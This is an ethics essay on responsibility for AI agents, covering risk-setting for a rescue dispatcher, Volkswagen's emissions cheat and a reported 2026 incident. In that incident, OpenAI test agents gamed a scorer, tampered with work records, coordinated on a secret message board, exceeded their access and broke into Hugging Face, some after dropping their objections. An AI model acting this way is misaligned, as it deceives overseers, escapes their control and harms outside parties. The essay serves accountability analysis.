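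An employer who sells other people's work can owe a customer compensation for an employee's lie without being to blame for it. But the employee is paid, can resign, and can help compensate the customer with her own money. The sales agent earns nothing for itself, so either the people who profit from its lies or the victim must bear the cost. This is a good reason to make the company pay, whether or not it is to blame.

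If the sales agent were a person, the company might wrong it as well as the retired man. Bartek Chomanski, whom Gudmunsen discusses, thinks it is manipulative to design artificial people with an overwhelming desire to serve, because this makes any other life almost psychologically impossible for them, even if they can reflect on what they want.

The manipulation argument is therefore a poor defence for a maker. If the sales agent is excused because the company fixed its values, the company had the control that blame requires. The remaining doubt is whether the company knew enough to be blamed. Its choices might be the most reliable cause of the lie even though it never foresaw the lie, as if Diana had assembled Ernie by accident. On Gudmunsen's view, the agent would then have an excuse. A company that had tested the agent properly would also have one, but only until the retired man complains.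 If the company keeps selling the agent's services unchanged after that, it is to blame for the next lie, whether or not the agent is excused.

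## A rescue dispatcher: on whose behalf does a machine choose?

A machine that makes decisions but cannot answer for them seems to be choosing on somebody's behalf. A self-driving car might choose for its owner, or for the company or regulator that decides how every car of that model will drive. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the difficulty of deciding whom a machine should act for.

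Johnson and Miller argue that computers are tethered to people, and Thoma asks which people. She distinguishes low-level agents, who would face a particular choice themselves if there were no machine, from high-level agents, who can control the choices of many machines at once. Drivers and local rescue services are low-level agents, while designers and regulators are high-level agents. A designer choosing on behalf of low-level agents asks what one rescue coordinator should do in one emergency, whereas a designer choosing on behalf of high-level agents asks what will happen when every machine in the fleet follows the same rule. Thoma argues that these questions can have different answers when the outcomes are uncertain.

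### One emergency

In Thoma's main example, an artificial dispatcher must send its only rescue team to one of two fatal accidents. At the first, the team would certainly save one person. At the second, it would have a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody. Thoma stipulates that the accidents are alike in every other morally relevant way.

Designers of artificial agents usually aim for a system that gives each possible outcome a score and picks the action with the highest expected score. If every life counts equally, the dispatcher will go to the second accident, where it can expect to save

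0.5 × 3 = 1.5 people.

A risk-neutral dispatcher maximises the expected number of lives saved. A risk-averse coordinator will accept a lower expected number to avoid the worst outcome, so she may send the team to the first accident. Thoma thinks that many people would do this even with time to reflect, and that it is neither irrational nor immoral. For readers who disagree, she lowers the chance of saving three people to 34 per cent. The expected number is then 1.02, so a risk-neutral dispatcher still sends the team to the second accident, but it is hard to see what would be wrong with saving one person for certain.

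The coordinator is cautious about risk itself. Economists often explain caution by saying that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. In a talk on the same problem, Thoma supposes that the value of money is the square root of the amount, so a guaranteed £100 is worth 10 and an even chance of £300 is worth only √300 ÷ 2 = 8.66. This does not explain the coordinator's caution, because she does not think the third life is worth less than the first. A dispatcher that maximises the expected number of lives saved does not take this caution into account.

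Most people are cautious, at least with money. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) cites experiments by Holt and Laury in which between 56 and 81 per cent of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition. These results make Thoma's guess more plausible, though they do not show how people would choose between accidents.

If the dispatcher acts for the coordinator, its designer should therefore allow it to be cautious. The designer may not know how cautious the coordinator is. The philosopher Lara Buchak recommends that anyone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a driver finds that the seatbelts in the back of her car are broken. She needs her passengers' permission to drive them without working belts, but she doesn't need it to fix the belts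 first and arrive late.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle counts the harm of exposing people to a loss but ignores the harm of depriving them of a chance at something better. Their example is a financial planner who is too cautious for his client. The objection is even stronger for the dispatcher, because three people lose a 50% chance of surviving when it chooses the safer option.

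### A hundred emergencies

Now suppose the designer has to choose one rule for 100 such emergencies, and that the result of each rescue is independent of the others. Always going to the first accident saves 100 people. Always going to the second saves 150 on average, and it does worse than the safe rule only if 33 or fewer of the 100 attempts succeed. The probability of this is

[C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, 33)] ÷ 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004,

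where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. This is less than one chance in 1,000, well within the limit of 0.5 per cent that Thoma gives.

A single coordinator who plays safe saves half a life fewer on average but avoids a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody. A designer who makes the whole fleet play safe saves 50 fewer lives on average and avoids only a tiny chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that machines acting for high-level agents should be risk-neutral in each choice, because the total result is almost certain to be better.

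Her other main example leads to the same conclusion with much smaller risks. A self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. A cautious driver might stay in the lane to avoid any risk of killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, however, staying in the lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is only 0.7 per cent.

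The number of cases needed to make the riskier rule almost certainly better depends on the odds. With a 34 per cent chance of saving three, 100 attempts would save 102 people on average, but the chance of saving fewer than 100 would still be about 46 per cent. It would take nearly 50,000 attempts to reduce the chance of doing worse to one in 1,000. A company that has sold many machines therefore still has to do this calculation to justify a gamble.

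The same reasoning can apply to a user. Thoma accepts that people who very often face a risky choice may have reason to be risk-neutral even from their own point of view. A coordinator in a small town may face the rescue dilemma once in her career, but a national rescue service might face it every week.

### When the rescues fail together

These calculations assume that the rescues are independent, but one storm can ground many teams on the same night. Suppose the correlation between the results of any two rescues is 0.1, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. The expected number of successes in 100 attempts is still 50, but the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the number varies, rises from 5 to

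√(25 × (1 + 99 × 0.1)) ≈ 16.5.

With so much more variation, having 33 or fewer successes is no longer a freak result. If the number of successes roughly follows a bell curve, the chances are as follows:

| Correlation between rescues | People saved on average | Chance of saving fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 150 | About 16% |
| 1 | 150 | 50% |

The average is the same in every row, so correlation makes no difference to someone who is already risk-neutral. But Thoma's argument is meant to persuade people who are cautious in single cases, and it relies on the gamble being almost certain to do better. With a one-in-six chance of doing worse, a regulator can reasonably be cautious about the fleet as well.

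A shared mistake about the odds is more serious because it can lower the average too. The gamble saves more people on average only if its chance of success is above one third. Suppose the software estimates that chance at 50 per cent, but in floods it is 30 per cent. Over 100 floods, the gamble would save 90 people on average, while the alternative would save 100. Human coordinators misjudge floods too, but they are less likely to all make the same mistake.

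*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan that when many institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated. Buying dispatchers from different companies may help less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

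The figure comes from exam questions and describes which mistakes the models made, not how often they failed together, so it cannot be used in the calculation for the dispatcher. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. For example, even independent models may fail together on questions that are hard for everyone. Still, the evidence is strong enough that a company should have to test whether its models are independent before relying on their independence.

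Designers can make some failures more independent of one another. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) suggests that where joint failure would be catastrophic, training models on separate parts of the data may be better than using the most accurate model everywhere. But it finds that training cannot, in general, make errors independent when they come from missing information. If the rescue records contain no floods, every dispatcher trained on them may misjudge floods.

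### Two sets of duties for one machine

If the dispatcher acts for the local coordinator, its designer has to find out how cautious the coordinator is and build a machine that chooses as she would on reflection. If it acts for whoever decides for the whole fleet, the designer has to estimate total deaths under each rule and check whether the rescues are likely to fail together. Someone will also have to explain to a family why the team left a person it could certainly have saved.

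The dispatcher is not a moral agent on either reading. An interpretivist can study its behaviour to decide whether it has goals, but not to decide whom it ought to act for. Two rescue services could run identical copies, one chosen to match its coordinator's judgement and the other to save the most lives across the country. Which set of duties a designer has depends on who has the authority to make the decision.

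Thoma argues that even if the machine acts for everybody involved, and they share responsibility for what it does, this does not tell the designer which rule to build. Even if everyone negotiates, they first have to agree whether they are discussing one emergency or thousands. She also thinks it would be unfair to blame designers for the extra deaths caused by a cautious rule that makes sense only for individual users, or to blame a user when a risk-neutral machine saves nobody.

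Thoma is right that one machine cannot follow both rules when they conflict, but people can still share responsibility for the rule it follows. If a rescue service buys a dispatcher whose rule the company has clearly explained, the service is responsible for adopting the rule and the company for designing it. If the company hid the rule, or the service had no real alternative, most of the responsibility stays with the company. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin also argue against leaving all the responsibility with individual users, because only some of them will have the bad luck to own a machine that faces a dangerous situation.

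### Should users set the level of risk?

Many people would object that the company should stay neutral and let each user choose a setting, because reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take. Some philosophers already recommend adjustable ethics settings for self-driving cars, and Thoma points out that they should want adjustable risk settings too.

This is a good proposal when users bear the risk themselves. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two model investment portfolios from 1970 to 2014. In the conservative one, $10,000 grew to about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14 per cent. The aggressive one reached about $892,000 but had a maximum loss of 44 per cent. An investor who would lie awake over the larger loss has good reason to accept the smaller gain. Medical choices are similar. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explores AI agents that would speak for patients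 in planning their future care, and notes that human proxies often reinterpret or override a patient's wishes under stress. A machine that followed those wishes more faithfully would better serve the purpose of a proxy.

Users also seem to want this kind of control. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found that students gave an AI agent a lot of freedom on low-stakes tasks but wanted it to ask before doing anything irreversible that other people would see. The study recommends letting users set an agent's autonomy for each task.

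But the coordinator is not risking her own life. In her talk, Thoma observes that restricting someone's choices to protect others is not usually paternalistic. She thinks imposing a particular attitude to risk on a user might still be paternalistic, but only if the choice was the user's to make, which is the point in dispute.

The people who need rescuing have a stronger claim to decide. Suppose there is one victim at the first accident and three at the second, and the residents of a town must choose a rule before anyone knows who the victims will be. A resident who is equally likely to be any of the four has a 1/4 chance of being saved under the safe rule. Under the riskier rule, her chance is

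3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.

She should prefer the riskier rule, no matter how cautious she is about her own life. This argument also counts against caution in a single emergency, but less strongly, because by then the team could certainly save an actual person.

The company should therefore not let each coordinator set how many lives to risk. Separate settings can also leave everyone worse off. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that if car owners could choose, each might pick a selfish setting even though all would prefer everyone to pick a more altruistic one.

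Clatterbuck and colleagues describe several of the many options between giving users complete control and giving them none, including machines that adapt to their users within fixed limits and machines whose caution varies with the task. A coordinator could reasonably decide when the dispatcher must get her confirmation, provided that the delay causes no deaths, while the rule for choosing between accidents stays the same everywhere.

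A fixed rule transfers power from many coordinators to whoever writes it. Thoma counts this as a real drawback, and Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that a few companies could come to make decisions that millions of people used to make, with little democratic oversight. For a dispatcher, the best remedy is to have a public authority choose the rule, since the residents whose lives depend on it can vote that authority out. The company would still have to tell the authority how many deaths to expect under each rule and how likely the rescues are to fail together.

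## Volkswagen's emissions software and OpenAI's agents

A public authority can oversee the rule a machine follows only if the company is honest about it, and Volkswagen was not. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discovered that the company had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and switched on equipment to keep emissions low during them. In ordinary driving, the software switched the equipment off, possibly to save fuel or improve performance, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

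Almost nobody would call Volkswagen's emissions software an agent, because it followed fixed instructions. In July 2026, by contrast, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. People disagree about whether such systems act or only seem to. Both cases involve cheating on a test, so comparing them helps show how much the dispute about agency changes their makers' obligations.

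### Who cheated on the emissions test?

According to *AI, agency and responsibility* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2018), Volkswagen's top management acknowledged setting two goals for the cars, a certain level of performance and compliance with the EPA's standards. Management claimed that the engineers had then acted alone. Allegedly, the engineers realised that their engines would never meet the standards without expensive improvements, did not want to take bad news to their superiors, and added the cheating software instead. This account does not clear management, which had set the goals and created a culture in which engineers were afraid to report failure.

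Courts convicted people at several levels of the company, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a few engineers kept the secret to themselves. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to a criminal penalty of 2.8 billion dollars. That year, a federal judge in Detroit sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud, sentencing two to prison and giving the other two suspended sentences. The trial of former chief executive Martin Winterkorn, who has denied wrongdoing, began in 2024 but soon stopped because of his health.

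Johnson and Verdicchio say that anything that has effects, even an alarm clock, has "causal agency". In this fraud, Volkswagen's software had only causal agency, whereas the company's managers and engineers also had "intentional agency", because they acted on intentions.

They explain the fraud as a whole through a combination of people and artefact that they call triadic agency. A user has a goal and delegates the work to a designer, who makes an artefact that produces the effects. By "user" they mean whoever commissions the artefact, so the users here were Volkswagen's top managers, not the people who drove the cars. The fraud needed all three, because the engineers would have had no reason to cheat without management's targets and no means of doing it without the software.

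Although the agency belongs to managers, engineers and software together, Johnson and Verdicchio hold only the humans responsible. They argue that we hold people responsible to motivate them to behave well, so responsibility should fall on those who can make harm less likely. An engineer who expected to go to prison might have refused to write the code, but threatening the software with punishment would not have changed how it ran.

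They then imagine a future Volkswagen that replaces its engineers with an advanced AI system and tells it to pass the EPA's test without making the car more expensive. The system reports that it has succeeded, but the EPA later finds that the system has written much the same cheating software as the engineers did in 2015. To find out who is responsible, Johnson and Verdicchio would go back to when management commissioned the AI system and people built it. Management might have asked for a system that solved problems whether or not the solutions were legal, or the builders might have failed to ask whether the company would use it for work that had to comply with the law.

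This is good advice for an investigator, but it does not prove that only humans can be responsible. Johnson and Verdicchio say a chasm separates computation from intention, but they admit they have no decisive evidence for it, and an interpretivist would deny it. Their practical argument could also support holding a machine responsible, if one ever behaved better because it expected to answer for what it did. Their method will always lead back to some human, since people built the first machine in any series, but finding that person does not show that she had enough knowledge or control to deserve blame. They accept that this knowledge and control become harder to show as human decisions become more distant from what the machine does.

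### Moral factors

Brey's *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (2014) offers a way to describe what the software contributed without calling it an agent. Brey starts with an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who counts both a police officer and a speed bump as agents because both enforce the rule that drivers slow down in a residential street. Thomas Powers and Johnson argued in 2004 that a speed bump is a moral agent but a pothole is not, because designers intended the bump to slow cars down. Brey replies that the intention belongs to the designers and traffic planners, not to the bump.

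He thinks we lose a useful distinction if we call both the officer and the speed bump moral agents. We can give the officer reasons, ask her to justify herself and blame her if she lets a friend speed past, but if the bump is damaging ambulances, we can only rebuild or remove it.

Brey therefore proposes the term "moral factor" for anything that helps determine a morally important outcome or influences how people behave morally. A factor is positive if it helps uphold a moral principle and negative if it helps violate one, and it can be intentional or accidental. Volkswagen's software was an intentional negative factor, because the engineers designed it to get around pollution limits. People can also be moral factors, but only people bear responsibility.

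Nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in at Hugging Face, so in this vocabulary the agents would count as an accidental factor. So would a pothole that nobody had noticed, which is a weakness because OpenAI's staff had noticed a good deal. Brey leaves the question of who was careless to the ethics of individual conduct. His approach is more useful for working out what to change. An investigator would list the tests OpenAI chose, how it trained the models, the software its agents shared and the monitoring it left out, and ask how each contributed.

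### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were language models that could work on long tasks by running commands on virtual computers. In July 2026, the company gave tens of thousands of them a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent received a program with a particular weakness and had to exploit that weakness to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. The instructions limited agents to that weakness and included a warning that any other method would fail. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but intended the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet.

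Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

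About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on part of Hugging Face's production system, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found how to work out the flag for any task without solving it. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a scorer would examine the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for a way to make a false solution look genuine, and searched Hugging Face for clues. OpenAI's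 version of the test did not check the record, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they already had.

METR also analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Another agent had assigned the work to 25 of them, and 21 gave helping the others as a reason. These categories overlap, and the counts may contain errors because an AI model did the sorting and the researchers had no time to check the results closely. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis, although it had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

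The researchers inferred these motives largely from the text that the models produced while working through a problem. A realist about agency may doubt that this text shows what was happening inside them. An interpretivist can point out that the explanation also fits what the agents did. They continued after they had the flags, which makes sense if they wanted to satisfy an imagined scorer but not if they wanted only the answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. Both motives were probably present, but the difference matters for designing the next test, because hiding the solutions more carefully would not have stopped agents that were looking for the scorer.

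### Misaligned, rogue or only following instructions?

OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as misaligned, meaning it departed from what the company wanted, and the record supports this. The agents broke the rule about which weakness to use, communicated when they were supposed to work alone and attacked a company unrelated to their task.

Calling the model misaligned is accurate, but it can make the problem sound like a defect that OpenAI merely found, when the company's own training contributed to it. In its technical report, OpenAI says that it trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI also found that during one of the training runs behind the model, attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of its tools became more common, and the training reinforced them. The company also lists safeguards that it failed to apply.

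Fortune (2026) used more dramatic language, calling the affair a "rogue AI incident". The phrase is accurate in that no human ordered the attack, but it is misleading if it suggests that the agents had abandoned their assigned task for some purpose of their own. Most of what they did was still an attempt to pass OpenAI's test. Greenblatt (2026) says in his short summary of the inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They tampered with the records of their work to fool an automatic scorer.

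An earlier article in Fortune (2026) erred in the opposite direction by saying that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". METR later found that agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. One agent described it as "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead. Another stopped because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, but resumed after a different agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical.

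These refusals make the agents better candidates than Volkswagen's software for Brey's category of "quasi-moral agents", systems that can deliberate about right and wrong but cannot bear responsibility. But an agent that drops its objection when a stranger tells it to proceed has not shown much understanding of why the objection mattered. Semler's condition that a moral agent must respond to moral reasons is also hard to apply, because the same model refused in some cases and took part in others.

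Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said on 25 September 2026 that he would resist describing AI agents as actors that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". He claimed that reviews of audit trails had shown that AI systems were carrying out the instructions they had been given, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He said that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

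This describes Volkswagen's software well. If Ferguson also meant it to cover the attack on Hugging Face, it conflicts with the published record. OpenAI had told the agents to use one weakness in one program. Some agents were following instructions when they joined the attack, but those instructions came from other agents.

Ferguson could reply that OpenAI told the agents to pass the test and that the attack was a means of passing it. But if a manager tells a courier to deliver a parcel by noon, and the courier runs a red light and injures someone, we would not say the injury was part of his instructions. We might still blame the manager if she had set a deadline no careful driver could meet, or if she knew he often ran red lights.

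This suggests a better basis for Ferguson's conclusion than the one he gives. If developers were liable only for what they told their agents to do, OpenAI could reply that its instructions ruled out the attack. A developer should also answer for methods its agents use that it had reason to expect and could have prevented. Ferguson is right that talk of a machine's own will should not excuse a company, but he does not need to claim that the machine did as it was told.

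### Four questions about both cases

We can compare the two companies without first deciding what their systems were:

| Question | Volkswagen | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | Top management | The staff who set up the test |
| Who chose the method? | People who designed and approved the software | No human; the agents, if they can choose |
| What was foreseeable? | The illegal pollution itself | Cheating and unauthorised access, though not this particular attack |
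| Who could have stopped it? | Anyone with authority over the software who knew what it did | Staff who could have paused the tests, at the latest from 27 June |

Volkswagen's engineers could not meet both of their targets with the engines they had, and many of OpenAI's agents had tasks that they could not solve by the permitted method. Neither company had given them a good alternative to cheating. The engineers were afraid to report failure, and OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up even when a task seemed impossible. OpenAI has since begun to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A company that sets a goal has a duty to make honest failure possible, whether people or machines are pursuing it. The engineers could still have refused to cheat, and their fear does not excuse them.

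The dispute about agency matters most to the question of who chose the method. People at Volkswagen decided that the cars would cheat, but no person decided that OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face. If the agents could make choices, they chose to attack, and if not, the attack resulted from their training and their situation without anyone choosing it. Matthias might see a responsibility gap here. But OpenAI had chosen the training and the situation, so people may have been careless earlier even though none of them chose the attack.

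That depends on what they could foresee. Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software would do, because they had designed it for that purpose. OpenAI did not expect an attack on Hugging Face, but its technical report records many earlier signs:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| By 26 May | Agents have gained internet access without permission, and a team at OpenAI has noticed some of this and some of the messages |
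| 26 June | Agents obtain administrator access to a service inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but the staff on call advise that stopping the test is not required |
| 4 July | The agents' activity makes the service unavailable |
| 7 July | After repairs, OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11 July | The agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's systems |

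On 26 May, agents created a repository on Hugging Face using login tokens that users of the site had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected with the later attack. But by the time the tests resumed, unauthorised access to outside services had become a realistic possibility. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

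OpenAI explains that the leaders who handled the problems in early July did not understand the importance of the message board. This is the problem of many hands again. One team had seen the board in May and the staff on call had seen it in June, but the leaders with the authority to keep the tests closed did not know what it meant. Volkswagen's management also said it had not known. If that is true of a particular manager, it may reduce her blame, but it is a weaker excuse for the company, because part of running a company is making sure that warnings reach the people who can act on them.

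OpenAI also had the means to stop the attack. It already monitored its models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitors after the attack with the benefit of hindsight. But OpenAI could have stopped the test without better monitors on 27 June, when its staff had found the message board and discussed whether to stop. Since the attack, it has told staff to pause a run after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

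Nearly all the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood to investigate, but it set the period they examined and excluded its safeguards and its response from their inquiry. It could also remove confidential information from their report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. We have good reason to believe OpenAI's account of its own mistakes, since it had no obvious motive to invent them, but less reason to assume the account is complete.

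On this evidence, Volkswagen's was the worse kind of wrongdoing. People there deliberately deceived a regulator and knew that their cars would break the law for as long as they were on the road. OpenAI was running tests meant to make its models safer, and the strongest case against it is for negligence. As with the two heating systems for a nursery, this judgement would be the same if everyone agreed that the agents were tools.

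If everyone agreed instead that the systems were agents, OpenAI's position might be slightly worse, because it would have had more reason to expect them to get round a repair. OpenAI removed their message board in early July, but they got round the repair within about a day of the tests resuming and had made another board by 8 July. When OpenAI found the first board, it should have asked why the systems had made it, as well as closing the route they had used.

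### A duty to tell the victims

If a faulty backup program copies a hospital's patient records to a public server, the company that ran the program has to tell the hospital immediately, so that the hospital can have the records removed and warn its patients. The hospital needs the warning just as urgently if an AI agent copies the records to improve its score on a test. The duty to disclose depends on what the company knows and what the victims need, and neither changes with the company's theory of agency.

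Ferguson suggests that the FTC's power to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches could also apply to AI developers. This proposal is stronger than his comparison with tools, because people who think the agents had wills of their own can accept it too. Volkswagen failed in a similar duty to disclose, with software that was plainly a tool. Part of Schmidt's crime was misleading US regulators about why the cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory.

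OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement fairly promptly once it understood what had happened. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved and told Hugging Face. It published its first public statement, OpenAI (2026), on 21 July.

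But by then Hugging Face had already discovered the attack and shut the agents out. OpenAI could not have warned it earlier because nobody at OpenAI was watching. If the duty to disclose covered only what a company knew, a company could avoid that duty by not looking. A company that runs systems capable of breaking into other people's computers therefore also has a duty to monitor those systems closely enough to notice a break-in.

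How a system behaves can affect what the warning should contain. OpenAI's agents posted 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials on their message board, where any other agent could use them. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of a service inside the company. People whose credentials were taken this way need to know that stopping the first agent may not be enough, and that they should replace every credential it could have passed on.

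## Experiments on blaming machines and their makers

Fortune called OpenAI's agents "rogue", while the chairman of the FTC compared such systems to tools. Psychologists can test whether descriptions like these change whom people blame by telling participants about a harm involving a machine and varying only how they describe the machine.

### Giving the machine a mind

In *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (PLOS ONE, 2024), Minjoo Joo presented participants with real cases of wrongdoing involving AI, such as software that attached racist labels to photographs. The participants rated how human-like the AI's mind seemed and how much they blamed the AI, its programmer, the company behind it and the government. In some versions, Joo gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby.

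Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed it considerably more. They also gave the company a smaller share of the blame when they had to divide it among the parties, but they did not blame the company less when they rated each party separately.

Part of this difference is arithmetic. Suppose a participant has 100 points of blame to hand out and gives 50 to the company, 30 to the programmer and 20 to the AI. If she gives the AI 40 because it has a hobby, she has to take 20 points from the others, even if she is as angry with the company as ever. Separate ratings better measure how much blame she thinks the company deserves, because blame is not a fixed amount. But people often have to choose one target, such as when a customer has time for only one complaint or a headline has room for only one culprit. Blaming the machine can then protect its maker.

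In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart (2021) tested whether a machine can also shield its user from blame. Their 347 participants read about an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new kind of fertiliser. The system's sophistication varied between groups. The more sophisticated it seemed, the more willing participants were to say that it knew about the risk, and those who said so blamed it more. The results also suggested that a more sophisticated system drew blame away from its user.

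In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023) found that a plain algorithm can also protect a company from blame. In eight studies, mostly about employers who discriminated against women, they varied whether a person or an algorithm had made the hiring decisions. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated, largely because they didn't think it was prejudiced, and they were less likely to hold the company responsible.

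These results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Bigman and colleagues compared a machine with a person, while Joo compared machines that seemed more or less like people. An employer that replaces a prejudiced recruiter with software may receive less blame because nobody seems to have meant any harm. If it then gives the software a name and a personality, it may receive even less because people can blame the software instead. All these participants were judging written stories, and people who had lost a job or been poisoned might be less forgiving.

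### Calling software an employee

Some companies already list AI agents on their organisational charts. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group tested whether this makes managers less careful. The analysis included 813 human resources and finance managers, according to *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, HeadTopics' Japanese summary of the experiment. The managers had 20 minutes to check five work documents that contained deliberate mistakes. Every manager saw the same documents, but the researchers attributed them to an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

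Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to how many mistakes managers found or how often they asked for further checks. But among managers whose companies put AI on the organisational chart, those who thought an AI employee had written the documents found 17 per cent fewer mistakes than those who thought an AI tool had, and asked for more checks by others. The researchers call this a "hot potato" effect, after the children's game in which players quickly pass on an object to avoid being caught with it. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* puts the reduction in mistakes found at 16 per cent.

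This evidence is weaker than it sounds. About 23 per cent of the managers in the initial survey worked at companies with AI on the chart. If the same was true of the 813, the result depends on roughly 190 people, a little over 60 for each of the three labels. The researchers assigned the labels but not the companies, so managers at those companies may have differed from the rest in other ways. The experiment also measured how carefully people checked a machine's work, not whom they blamed. It does suggest one way a label could cause harm before anyone assigns blame.

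### The Wharton survey

Few business leaders seem to blame the vendor first when an AI system makes a serious mistake at work. Researchers at the Wharton School and the market research firm GBK Collective asked more than 1,000 managers, executives, owners and founders who should answer for such a mistake, for Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report*, titled *The Adaptive Advantage* (13 October 2026). According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter chose the employee using the system, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Only about 10 per cent chose the AI vendor, and about as many were unsure.

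Jeremy Korst, who helped lead the study, told Bloomberg that when he asked senior leaders the question, their most common reply was that they had never thought about it (Báo Hà Tĩnh, *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*). The survey may therefore have recorded first reactions more than settled opinions.

The low figure for vendors may understate how many leaders think vendors are at fault. The reported shares add up to about 95 per cent, so each leader probably picked one answer, as in Joo's version where participants had to divide the blame. A leader who thought the employee and the vendor were both at fault could not have said so. Some leaders may also have taken "answer for" to mean deserving blame, while others took it to mean putting the mistake right.

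Leaders may also have imagined mistakes for which the vendor really was less to blame. Entrepreneur describes a large American retailer where an employee used AI to automate customer emails. Because of an error in the employee's instructions, the system sent false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The retailer had also let the system send thousands of messages without anyone checking a sample, and whoever set it up that way was partly its designer. Counting only the vendor therefore underestimates how many leaders blamed a designer of some kind.

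### The nearest human

The employee who wrote the instructions risks becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame.

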